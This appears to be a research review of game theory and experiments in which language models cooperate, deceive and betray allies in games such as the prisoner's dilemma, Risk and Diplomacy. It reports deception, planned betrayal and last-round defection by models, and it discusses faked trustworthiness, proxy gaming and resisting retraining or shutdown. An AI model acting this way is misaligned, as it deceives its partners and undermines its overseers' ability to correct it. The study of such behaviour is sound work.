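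Yudkowsky and Soares think the maximiser is comparing the wrong things. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. In their alternative, functional decision theory, the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The driver has a model of that procedure, so her prediction depends on the same output, just as two working calculators on opposite sides of the world must give the same answer to a sum. If the hitchhiker imagines refusing to pay, he must also imagine that the driver foresaw this and left him behind, so he pays without needing a bond or a contract.

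One objection is that problems like this reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the driver doesn't care how the hitchhiker reasons, only whether he will pay. They also argue that if it would be rational to bind oneself in advance, it is rational to act as though one had. But they admit they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about what would happen if a fixed procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. They call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

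The theory also applies to the two traders on their last day. Suppose the buyer predicts the seller's choice correctly with probability a and does whatever it expects the seller to do. On average, the seller gets 3a if it cooperates and 5(1 − a) + a = 5 − 4a if it defects. A seller that follows functional decision theory therefore cooperates when a is above 5/7, or about 71%. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decisions to judging it by its reputation, but the buyer would need better evidence than the seller's record of good deliveries.

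This helps explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can hold both that a rational agent pays the driver and that a superintelligence would not keep a bargain with humans. The agent has a reason to pay only if the driver's decision depended on whether the agent would in fact pay. If humans help an AI because of a guess that would have been the same whether or not it was going to repay them, functional decision theory gives the AI no reason to do so. The theory is therefore a more promising basis for cooperation among AIs that understand each other well than between an AI and people who cannot predict it.

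### Caring about the partner

An agent that cares about its partner may cooperate without having promised anything. Hume noted that people do favours for those they love without expecting to gain by it, and that promises exist for dealings with everyone else. He thought people keep promises only from interest or a sense of duty, whereas a father is naturally inclined to look after his children.

Let w be the weight an agent puts on its partner's payoff, where its own payoff has a weight of 1. If it cooperates with a cooperator, each gets 3, which is worth 3 + 3w to the agent. If it defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0, which is worth 5. Cooperation is at least as good in a single round when

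3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3.

In Mohseni's terms, where the two weights add up to 1, this is an alignment (α) of 0.4.

A smaller amount of care can still make cooperation easier to sustain when the agents don't know which round will be last. If both have a w of 0.2, grim trigger can sustain cooperation when β is at least 0.37, instead of 0.5 for agents that do not care. But if they know which round is last, both still defect from the start, because defection remains the better choice in any single round.

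Cooperation based on care, unlike self-interested cooperation, need not weaken as the partner becomes less useful. In the earlier example of one-sided decline, the agent's payoffs from cooperating with a cooperator and from defecting on one fall by the same amount, so the minimum w stays at 2/3 even if the partner contributes nothing. A growing temptation to defect is more dangerous because it can raise that minimum. If the agent could gain 20 by a betrayal that reduced its partner's payoff by 3, w would have to be at least 6.7. This is similar to Mohseni's result that an AI with insatiable goals must care more as it becomes more capable.

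A caring agent is also easy to exploit. With a w of 2/3 or more, it does best to cooperate whatever its partner does, so if its partner defects, it gets 0 and the defector gets 5. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank explained how such care could still benefit the people who feel it. People who would feel guilty about cheating can be trusted even when cheating would benefit them, so they attract partners who would avoid a known cheat. Guilt that feels as bad as losing 2 points would deter a trader from defecting on the last day, much as a deposit of 2 would, but without anyone having to hold the money.

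This works only if other people can recognise the emotion. Frank argued that they can, because blushes, facial expressions and tones of voice are hard to fake. In experiments by Frank and his colleagues, strangers who talked for half an hour before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma predicted each other's choices better than chance. Frank still expected some cheats to survive, because when nearly everyone is honest, people stop checking and cheating becomes easier.

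*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* suggests that in situations like the hitchhiker's, evolution selects for minds that can repay a favour when they have nothing more to gain, and that repaying it may feel like something one "should" do. AIs have no such evolutionary history, although developers could select for similar dispositions. Selection could also work against these dispositions, since AIs that give less to humans may spread faster.

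The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued in August 2025 that humans can survive alongside AIs only if the AIs care about them. He did not think people could keep AIs submissive once the AIs were much smarter than people. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI. He said it was not clear how to do this.

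Hinton's comparison shows that care can work without equal power or any expectation of repayment, but not that developers can create such care. Mothers evolved to look after infants who carry their genes, and an AI has no similar connection to humans. A mother also makes most of a baby's decisions, which is more control than many adults would want to give an AI. If an AI cared about people but not about keeping its word, it might break a promise to let them shut it down because it thought that would be better for them. An AI that kept its word without caring might do nothing for people beyond what it had promised.

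### Faked dispositions, proxies and retraining

Parfit pointed out that it may be best to seem trustworthy without being so, because such an agent gets into good agreements and can still break them whenever it is safe. In Gauthier's model, if an AI's ability to deceive reduces q from 0.9 to 0.4, the average payoff of a would-be defector rises from 1.4 to 3.4, which is more than an honest agent gets. Parfit thought that cheap and accurate lie detectors might one day make everyone easy to read. People would need something comparable for AIs, because a language model does not blush and can write sincere-sounding promises and expressions of care whatever it is going to do.

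An AI could also care strongly and sincerely about the wrong thing. Suppose developers train it to value its partner's reported satisfaction, and it learns to make the report show 3 even when the partner really gets 0. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 3w to the AI and defecting is worth 5 + 3w, so defecting is better by 2 however large w is. The AI may behave exactly as if it cared about people while they can check the reports, and may behave differently only once they no longer can.

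Even a genuine disposition to cooperate may not last from one version of a model to the next. Suppose a human partner can help an AI now in return for a promise. The partner gets 3 if the AI keeps the promise, 0 if it breaks it, and 1 if there is no deal, so the deal is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI keeps its promise is above one third. If each new version has a 90% chance of keeping the disposition, the chance that it survives is about 35% after ten versions and 31% after eleven. At eleven versions the deal is no longer worthwhile for the partner, even if the original model was completely honest when it made the promise.

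An AI that could resist retraining might avoid this problem. Hinton expected most AIs with maternal instincts to want to keep them, because they would not want people to die. But an AI that cared about reported satisfaction would have the same kind of reason to resist when developers tried to correct it.

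## Whether language models defect in the last round

A language model that cooperates only for later benefits should stop cooperating when it knows it is in the last round. Researchers have tested dozens of models in games with an announced last round, and the results are very mixed.

The final-round drop, the fall in cooperation between the second-last round and the last, is a more useful measure of instrumental cooperation than last-round defection alone. A model that defects in the last round may have defected in every earlier round too, so it is not necessarily an instrumental cooperator.

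### What people do

People cooperate in games with a known end, contrary to what backward induction predicts, but they cooperate less as the end approaches. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts human cooperation in the last round at 10% to 20%, citing work that includes a 2018 paper by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel.

A known ending also lowers cooperation over the whole game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) gives figures from a human experiment that compared games of fixed length with games of the same average length that could end after any round. People cooperated 21% of the time in games fixed at four rounds and 38% in games that averaged four. For two rounds, the figures were 10% and 27%. Even in one-round games, people cooperated about 10% of the time.

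These averages could come from a few people who nearly always cooperate or from many who occasionally do. Jung and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Mao and colleagues in which some people kept cooperating even after their partners defected. These "resilient cooperators" helped sustain cooperation among everyone else.

### Gemini, Claude and GPT in round ten

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of them were about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the current round and the total number of rounds. The choices had neutral labels such as J and F, so a model could not simply pick the word "cooperate".

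These are the cooperation rates for some of the models, averaged over the cooperation games:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Change from 9 to 10, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 56% | 57% | +1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 100% | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 100% | 65% | 56% | −8 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | 61% | 32% | −29 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 63% | 30% | 0% | −30 |
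| **GPT-4.1** | 90% | 47% | 1% | −46 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 54% | 0% | −54 |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2% | 1% | 1% | −1 |

In round nine, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often. In round ten, Gemini did not cooperate in any game, while Claude cooperated about as often as before. A partner who had seen only round nine could not have told them apart, and the buyer of machine time who has received 364 good deliveries is in a similar position. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate in round ten was also close to zero, but it had never been above 3%.

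Gemini's behaviour fits that of an instrumental cooperator that expects its partner to reciprocate. With the usual payoffs, a player facing tit for tat earns the most by defecting only in round ten. Affonso compares this behaviour to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player acts like a committed cooperator until near the end. The Gemini 3 models' explanations changed when their choices did, often mentioning trust and reputation up to round nine, then switching to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten.

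### Whether Claude values cooperation for its own sake

Affonso suggests that the Claude models whose cooperation drops little or not at all in the final round value cooperation for its own sake. Fairness and mutual benefit appear in their reasoning even in round ten. But he accepts that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these games.

The 57% figure for Opus 4.6 is difficult to interpret because Opus played against fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, always cooperating, always defecting and choosing at random, and played each only once per game. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If it kept to those rates in the last round, and 58% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, it would cooperate in 0.58 × 92.8% + 0.42 × 4.5%, or about 56%, of games. A rate of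 57% could therefore mean that Opus cooperated with nearly every partner that was still cooperating. The use of fixed strategies also makes the comparison with the human figure of 10% to 20% unreliable, because people in those experiments played against other people, who were also defecting more as the end approached.

The final-round drop is more informative because the mix of strategies was the same in rounds nine and ten. The percentages for Opus 4.6 correspond to cooperation in 40 of 72 games in round nine and 41 of 72 in round ten. With so few games, chance could hide a modest drop, but it is unlikely to hide one as large as Gemini 3 Pro's, from 33 of 61 games to none.

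The averages also include a game in which players take from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Even a selfish player has reason to hold back in the last round of that game, so restraint there is weak evidence about a model's values.

Opus 4.6 behaved more like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who keeps agreements only with others who keep them, than like an agent that simply wants its partner to do well. With the usual payoffs, an agent that cares enough about its partner to cooperate with a cooperator in a single round should also cooperate with a defector, which Opus almost never did. However, a habit of copying the partner's last move would produce much the same record without any concern for fairness.

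Opus also gave up very little by cooperating in round ten. Against a partner that was still cooperating, defecting would have gained it 2 extra points in the standard prisoner's dilemma and 4 in the harshest version. A model that passes up such a small gain might still defect for a larger one.

Claude models also differ in whether their cooperation drops in the final round. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round ten as in round nine, whereas its successor, Sonnet 4.6, showed no drop. This difference isn't visible in their overall cooperation rates, which were 69% and 71%.

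Overall cooperation rates changed greatly between generations of other developers' models. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 29% for Gemini 2.5 and 57% for Gemini 3. But neither company's models as a whole followed a steady trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro. So a firm that replaces its purchasing agent with a newer model can't assume the new one will treat suppliers the same way.

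Affonso also suggests that more capable Claude models cooperate more, since Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 71%. Their partners probably explain some of that gap. Haiku mostly played other language models, and its partners had cooperated in only half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72% for Opus's. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each move at its usual rate, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time.

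### Other games with a known end

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) also found that cooperation collapsed towards the end of a game. Groups of three agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large played a public goods game that they knew would last ten rounds. In each round, an agent could keep 10 points or put them into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied and divided equally among the three. With a multiplier of 2.9, an agent got back 9.67 of the 10 points it contributed, a loss of 0.33. With a multiplier of 1.1, it lost 6.33. The agents contributed more when the multiplier was higher, but in the last rounds they converged on keeping their points.

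This decline could have happened even if no agent knew when the game would end. The experimenters had told some of the agents to be selfish, and an agent in a three-player group can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the other contributor. Cooperation could therefore have declined gradually as the agents reacted to each other.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models, ranging in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round public goods game. People playing the same game started by contributing about half of their 20 tokens and then gave 0.91 tokens less each round on average. The models' contributions generally stayed level or rose. Even when the prompt announced the last round, the largest model gave its usual amount at every randomness setting but one.

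Yet the same model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that the model recognises the type of game and recalls a suitable level of cooperation, without working out what the last round implies. As Teo acknowledges, this may be true only of smaller models, since some larger ones in Affonso's study did defect at the end.

Small models can also defect for reasons unrelated to the end of the game. Jung and colleagues had groups of five agents, running on models with 7 billion to 12 billion parameters, play repeated ten-round matches. People in such experiments tend to cooperate for a while and then defect until the end, but the agents often switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, or defected at random early on.

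In a related test, a reasoning model justified defecting by calculating the payoffs for the current round alone. If its partner cooperated with probability p, it expected 3p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 from defecting, so it defected. The model was ignoring future rounds, whereas backward induction requires careful reasoning about them. It cooperated more with generous partners after Jung and colleagues reminded it that the best move in a single round might not give the highest total.

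Some models explain their last-round defection as the theory predicts. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, told models to maximise their own scores. In the last round of a three-round prisoner's dilemma, a Mixtral model noted that its partner had cooperated twice, but it still defected, explaining that there were no future rounds to consider. A Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion parameters gave a similar reason for keeping its tokens in round ten of a public goods game. These models evidently understood why the last round was different, but their choices are weak evidence of what they would do without the instruction to maximise their scores.

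Learning about last rounds in short games can also damage cooperation in longer ones. Madmoun and Lahlou had Claude Opus 4.1 write advice for the agents after a series of short games. After a three-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude advised them either to cooperate unconditionally or to defect from round one, because reputations had no time to form. The agents then played a ten-round public goods game in which they could punish free-riders. Agents given this kind of advice earned 154 tokens on average, compared with 212 for agents that had played no earlier games and 251 for agents that had played the same short games but received neutral advice. One agent cited the earlier lessons as its reason for defecting in the first of the ten rounds.

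### Hidden endings and newer models

When models do not know which round is last, they can keep cooperating until the end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs and exchange messages. The game always lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The models cooperated about 95% of the time in the first two rounds and 90% in the last five.

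The seven models included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cooperated in only 6% and 8% of rounds in Affonso's games. They must have cooperated more often here for the average to be so high. Hiding the end may have helped, but so may the messages or the more cooperative partners.

The first version of this study reported a decline in cooperation that was mostly due to a recording error. In 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, Kimi K2 used up its token limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. The error made cooperation appear to fall to 76%, so an apparent collapse near the end of a game is worth checking against the models' actual answers.

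Studies from October 2026 show that last-round choices can be misleading even without such errors. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds and risk losing what they have kept if the pool misses its target. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stopped contributing in the last round when the group had already reached the target, so stopping did not harm the others. Qwen3-235B appeared to stop because it was the last round, whether or not the group had reached the target. Only Qwen3-235B's choice looks like the defection that repeated-game theory predicts.

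Small changes in communication can also have a large effect on last-round cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) measured it between pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents told to be selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated at least 88% of the time when they sent each other numbers, but only 18% when they used ordinary language. With ordinary language, they also cooperated only 10% of the time in a stag hunt, where a player gains nothing by defecting on a partner who cooperates. The agents may therefore have defected because they were acting out their assigned role or distrusted each other, rather than because they calculated what they could gain in the last round.

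### Values, poor reasoning or imitation

Poor reasoning could explain why some small models ignore the last round, but is a less convincing explanation for Claude. To defect in the tenth round, a model only has to notice that its choice can't affect anything later, without working backwards through all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can evidently see when defection earns more points, since it almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games, where it was instructed to maximise its own points. Still, a model that can work this out may not do so unless the prompt gives it a reason to. Affonso planned to vary the models' stated goals but did not do so on a large scale.

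If Claude values fairness, that would explain why Opus 4.6 kept cooperating with partners that had cooperated, but not why Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 behaved so differently in round ten. Different training may have given them different values, or they may have similar values that affect their choices only under some prompts. Perrault and Wilder's results for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 fit the second possibility better, since changing the prompt was enough to make that model less even-handed.

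The idea that models imitate human text can explain almost any result, which makes it hard to test. A model that imitates people in experiments should cooperate less towards the end, as the agents in the three-player game did. A model that imitates a game theory textbook should defect in the last round, as Gemini did. A model that imitates a fair-minded person might keep cooperating, as Opus did. The explanation is useful only if it also lets us predict which kind of text a model will imitate. That probably depends largely on how the developer trained the model, since Affonso found that the developer predicted a model's cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did.

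Imitation and values may not be alternatives, either. A model might learn from human text to act like a fair-minded person, and then do so reliably in situations the text never described. Its partners would benefit just as much as if it had become fair in some other way, but they would have more reason to worry if its fairness depended on recognising a familiar kind of game.

Instrumental cooperation is the simplest explanation of both Gemini 3 Pro's choices and its stated reasons. Opus 4.6 seems disposed to reciprocate even at the end of a game. Affonso's results do not establish whether that disposition is a stable value, a habit or a role.

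### An experiment to separate them

*Coopshift* (2026) comes close to the experiment needed to separate these explanations. It gave the same history to versions of one model from different stages of training and asked each for its choice in round 41. One prompt said that the game would end after this round. The other said that there was a 99% chance of another round and that later rounds would reveal the choice, and it told the model to maximise its long-run points.

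The effect varied between games and between stages of training. In a public goods game, the prompt about future rounds made the version of a model trained on example answers more cooperative, but made the aligned version less cooperative. The second result is surprising, because an agent that cooperates for the sake of later gains would normally have more reason to do so when future rounds are likely. But the prompts also differed in the goal they gave the model and in how they described the visibility of its choice, and any of these differences could have affected the results.

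A cleaner experiment would keep the goal the same and change only whether the round was the last. The partner would have cooperated in every earlier round, so that the model had no betrayal to punish. Experimenters could then vary the last round in ways that should affect the model differently depending on why it cooperates:

| Change to the last round | Model that values cooperation | Model that has not thought about the end | Model that imitates familiar text |
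|---|---|---|---|
| **The prompt points out that no later round depends on the choice** | Still cooperates | May start to defect | May follow the cue in the wording |
| **The partner's points no longer benefit anyone** | Cooperates less, if it cares about the partner | Little change | Little change, unless the text it imitates treats this case differently |
| **An unfamiliar story replaces the game, with the same payoffs** | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | May behave differently |

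Experimenters would also need to ask the model, in a separate conversation, which choice would earn it more. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, poor reasoning would be an unlikely explanation for its cooperation. They could then raise the temptation from 2 points to 20 or 200 to see how much the model would give up to keep cooperating.

A model might still behave well because it recognised the experiment as a test, so the unfamiliar story should look like ordinary work. It could be set on the last day of a contract for machine time, with the end date somewhere in the paperwork and no mention of a game.

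## Whether AI allies betray each other when only one can win

Partnerships can also end without a set timetable. In a game with a single winner, two players may help each other for most of the game, but once one can win alone, the other is only an obstacle. Researchers have put language models into several games of this kind. The main question is whether the models drop an ally at that point, and whether they plan to from the start.

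The winner also chooses when the game ends. A player that can win this turn knows that β has dropped to 0, but its victim may not know this is the last turn and may still be cooperating.

### An alliance that ended on the winning turn

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 1,100 games of a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of which form four corner regions. Each player has a secret goal of holding two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to achieve theirs wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once a turn, a player can open a private conversation and make a non-binding deal, such as to send troops to each other's land or not to attack each other.

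Four corners have only two diagonals, so at least two of the four players must want the same land. Players with different diagonals make better allies, because neither needs the land the other wants. Even their alliance has a limit, because when one of them finishes first, the other loses.

O'Neill and colleagues describe one game in detail. On turn 3, Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted. Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green on turn 6. Blue later turned on Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and had renewed the alliance by turn 14 to use Blue's support. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won.

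Yellow behaved like a purely instrumental cooperator, but O'Neill and colleagues chose this game as an illustration. To measure how agents usually behave, they tested six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 82 games, one person played against three AI agents, and in matching games all four players were AI agents.

| | Agreements kept | Negotiations with deception | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
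| **Mixed AI agents** | 70.2% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 77.7% | 31.2% | 44.6% |
| **Humans** | 65.4% | Not measured | 41.5% |

The difference in how often people and the mixed agents kept agreements is small enough to be chance, but the difference between people and Gemini is not. To estimate deception, O'Neill and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, read the agents' private reasons and judge whether they were trying to mislead. They could not do this for people, who left no record of their private reasons.

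Gemini kept more of its agreements than the other agents did, but it also deceived more often. A player can mislead an ally without breaking an agreement, as Yellow did when it hid its goal. O'Neill and colleagues also told agents to use deception when necessary. Deception rose from 21% of negotiations to 83%, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 71% to 62%. An ally that judged these agents by how often they kept agreements would have missed most of the increase in deception.

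O'Neill and colleagues do not report when agents broke their promises, so their study doesn't show whether betrayals cluster near victory. Games among the mixed agents averaged 15 negotiations, which led to about 14 deals containing a little over two agreements each. The agents broke about nine of the roughly 32 agreements in each game. A winner has at most three opponents left to betray on the last turn, so unless it broke several promises to each of them, most of the broken promises came earlier. Some may not have been betrayals, since an agent that promised to join an attack might have lost the troops it needed.

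Agents were more reliable when they stayed with one partner. When prompted to choose one ally at the beginning and return to it every turn, they kept 77% of their agreements and deceived in only 7% of negotiations. Repeated-game theory would predict this, but the agents were told to keep returning "regardless of circumstances", so they may have just been following instructions. They also won less often, 16.7% of the time compared with 22.2%, though that difference could be due to chance.

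### Whether agents plan for the end of an alliance

In a self-enforcing coalition, members refuse to attack a partner because they can see who would be attacked next. A player who thinks this far ahead should also be careful about making an ally stronger. In *Cooperate to Compete*, each player receives two troops a turn that it can only give away. People promised such help 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 times for the mixed agents.

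This could mean that the agents thought less about the day their ally would become a rival. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro promised help even more often, 0.52 times per deal, and won about as often as people did. Its generosity may have gained it something more valuable, such as an ally's trust or a peaceful border.

Some models explicitly plan for the end of an alliance. In *Elimination Game Benchmark*, the developer lechmazur had eight models talk in public and in private pairs, then vote in secret to remove one model each round. When two were left, the eliminated models chose the winner. An ally is useful in the early votes, but later it competes for one of the last two places.

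In one message from these games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet called another player its closest ally but said it had to end the alliance because that player would be too strong to face in the final rounds. DeepSeek R1 advised a partner to "keep P6 trusting until we pivot". A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons before answering used the logic of coalition theory to defend itself, warning a member of a three-player alliance that one of the three would become expendable once Claude was gone and asking whether that player was sure it would be someone else.

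These models are from early 2025, so this kind of planning is not new. But lechmazur picked the messages because they were entertaining, so they are weak evidence of how often models plan this way or carry out such plans.

The board game Diplomacy tests alliances over a longer period. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, which support their armies and fleets, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players can exchange private messages before each move, but no promise is binding. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had various models play France against six copies of a smaller model, Devstral-Small. The other players usually became less friendly towards a player as its forces grew, which makes sense if they expect the leader to turn on them.

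OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the others even when it had a large army, which may have lowered its score. With messages allowed, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi K2, a gap that could easily be chance. Without messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, it gave up points by staying loyal when it no longer needed to. The results could also mean that Kimi K2 gained more from talking than o3 did, and o3's private reasons for sparing an ally would be better evidence than the scores.

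It is also hard to say when an ally stops being useful. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that in games between people, winners used negotiation tactics such as reasoning and reassurance more than losers did at every stage, including when they held many supply centres. A player close to victory may still need its allies' help, or at least need them not to notice how close it is. Li and colleagues counted tactics but did not measure whether the players were sincere.

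### How eliminated models vote

A player who has already lost has nothing to gain by helping anyone, so its choices can reveal a preference that does not depend on its own success. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports 999 games that include such choices. Each game has seven players drawn from a pool of 49 models. In each of five rounds, the players talk privately, give speeches and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists.

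When the finalists came from different developers, eliminated models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer than other models were. This figure accounts for some developers' models being more popular with everyone. The preference was strongest among OpenAI models, at 15.7 points. The estimates were 10.4 points for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, but any of these three could be due to chance.

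This looks like loyalty, but the players had anonymous labels such as PXBB, so a model could recognise a related model only by its writing style. Models do notice similarities in style. In a sample game, one player pointed out that two others were using almost identical phrases and accused them of working together.

Models could show this preference without recognising each other, though. Models from one developer may have learned similar ideas about what makes a good speech, and so find each other's speeches convincing. That explanation assumes less than loyalty does. Murphy's calculation also does not account for alliances, so it is possible that models with similar styles became allies earlier in the game and then voted for an ally. To test these explanations, researchers could have an unrelated model rewrite the final speeches in a neutral style, which should weaken the preference if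 it came from shared style. They could also tell the voters who made each finalist, which should strengthen the preference if it came from loyalty.

The sample game also shows how the rules can force a betrayal. One player, XTFR, had agreed with both ZJLW and PXBB not to vote against them. By the fifth round only these three were left, and each had to vote against one of the others, so XTFR had to break one of its agreements. It voted against ZJLW, its ally since the first round. It then told the eliminated players, who now included ZJLW, that this vote proved it put its standards before its relationships, but they chose PXBB as the winner.

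The eliminated players pick the winner, so a finalist still needs the goodwill of allies it helped eliminate. This gives even a selfish player a reason to treat them decently, or at least to justify itself to them. Defeated allies in *Cooperate to Compete* have no such influence over who wins.

### So Long Sucker, with and without people

John Nash and three other game theorists designed the four-player game So Long Sucker in 1950. Players place coloured chips on piles and capture chips from each other. A player who runs out of chips is eliminated unless another player donates one. The last survivor wins, so allies can keep each other in the game for a while but can't win together.

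*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a hobby project from early 2026, began with 146 games among AI models. In the longest games, Gemini 3 Flash often persuaded other models to leave chips with it in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return them later, then declared the bank closed. When four copies of Gemini played each other, they never mentioned a bank. They took turns fairly, and each won about a quarter of the games. The project's maker believes that Gemini exploits partners it considers weaker, and this may be true. But four copies of one model are also likely to suggest similar plans, which makes it easy to agree on taking turns.

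The deception worked much less well against people. In 605 completed games, each with one person and three AI players, the person won 88.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash won 3.7%. The maker attributes this more to the AI players' habit of fighting each other than to people's ability to spot lies. When an AI player captured a pile and could remove someone's chip, it chose another AI's chip 86% of the time. Random choices would have produced about 67%, since two of its three opponents were AIs. The AI players wore each other down, and the person defeated whoever was left. The AIs never allied against the strongest player, though that alliance would have helped them most.

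Faults in the game make these win rates unreliable as a measure of social skill. Players complained that the game sometimes stopped accepting moves, and that some models lost track of who held which chips or announced eliminations that had not happened. Only about one in ten sessions reached the end. The maker reported in one account that Gemini won 70% of the longest games against other models, and in another that it won 90%. People may have won so often partly because they understood the rules better than the models did.

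### How much the rules explain

In a game with one winner, a player has to abandon its allies at some point, much as a poker player has to bluff, even if it cares about them. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let w again be the weight an agent puts on its ally's result relative to its own. Winning is worth 1 to the agent and letting the ally win is worth w, so the agent prefers to win whenever w is below 1.

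An agent with a w of 0.9 would cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but on the winning turn of *Cooperate to Compete* it would betray its ally, just as a selfish agent would. Yellow's last move is therefore almost no evidence of whether it cared about Blue. Its earlier lies are slightly better evidence, but they also served the goal it had been given.

The instructions also encouraged this behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues told agents that only one player could win, that deals were not binding and that they should adapt their approach as deals changed. The command for starting a conversation was "collude". The researchers note that the models did things in the game that they would refuse to do if asked directly. This is concerning if an agent might treat real work as a game, but it doesn't show that an agent would. Murphy also warns that *Agent Island* is a low-stakes game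 and that models might behave differently when more depended on the result.

Even the rates of deception are hard to attribute to the rule that only one player can win. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation, with prompts that mentioned neither deception nor strategy. The agents' messages were deceptive 28.65% of the time when all the agents had aligned goals, 21.65% when they were competitors, and 19.31% in mixed groups. Shi and colleagues measured deception differently from O'Neill and colleagues, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, if agents with aligned goals mislead each other this often, a rate of 20% among rivals is weak evidence that rivalry caused the deception.

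A planned betrayal is better evidence of an agent's intentions than a broken promise, because an agent that breaks a promise may only have changed its mind. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* asks models to announce a move publicly before choosing one, and reports that leading models readily break these promises for their own gain. *When Agents Lie* (2026) extends this to repeated games and adds a private planning stage. An agent that already plans to defect when it makes a promise never meant to keep it. The same method would work for alliances. Researchers could record on every turn what each player planned to do with its ally once the player was about to win, then compare those plans with what it did.

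The goals and values experimenters give agents can also lead to betrayal, even when the rules don't require a single winner. *Human Values Matter* (2026) describes a simulated community in which agents earn wages, exchange gifts and sometimes attack each other. In a version where the agents' values did not include benevolence, one agent gave another money to strengthen their alliance while planning attacks, and the alliance ended in betrayal. This is a single example, but experimenters could test how values affect betrayal by changing only the agents' values and keeping the rules the same.

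### Games that allies can win together

Allies in standard Diplomacy can avoid a final betrayal by agreeing to a draw. Suppose two allies have beaten everyone else and can share a draw worth half a win to each. If one attacks, either it wins outright or its partner does, so a selfish agent attacks when its chance of winning is above one half. If three allies could share a draw worth a third of a win to each, it would attack when its chance was above one third. Larger alliances are therefore harder to hold together at the end, unless attacking also becomes riskier.

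An even draw is a good test of whether an agent keeps its word. An agent that kept a promise to accept a draw when it had a 90% chance of winning would give up 0.4 of a win on average. But the draw is a poor test of whether the agent cares about its partner, because even an agent that does would prefer to attack if it were more likely than not to win. If p is its chance of winning and w is the weight it gives its partner's result relative to its own, the draw is worth 0.5 + 0.5w and an attack is worth p + (1 − p)w. The attack is better whenever p is above 0.5, for any w below 1, because the two results always add up to one win. The agent gains exactly what its partner loses, and it values its own gain more.

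An agent's choice can reveal care for its ally only if the shared result is worth more in total than a win. If each ally got 0.8 from sharing, a selfish agent certain to win would still attack, because winning is worth 1. An agent with a w of 0.25 or more would not, because sharing would be worth at least 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1 to it.

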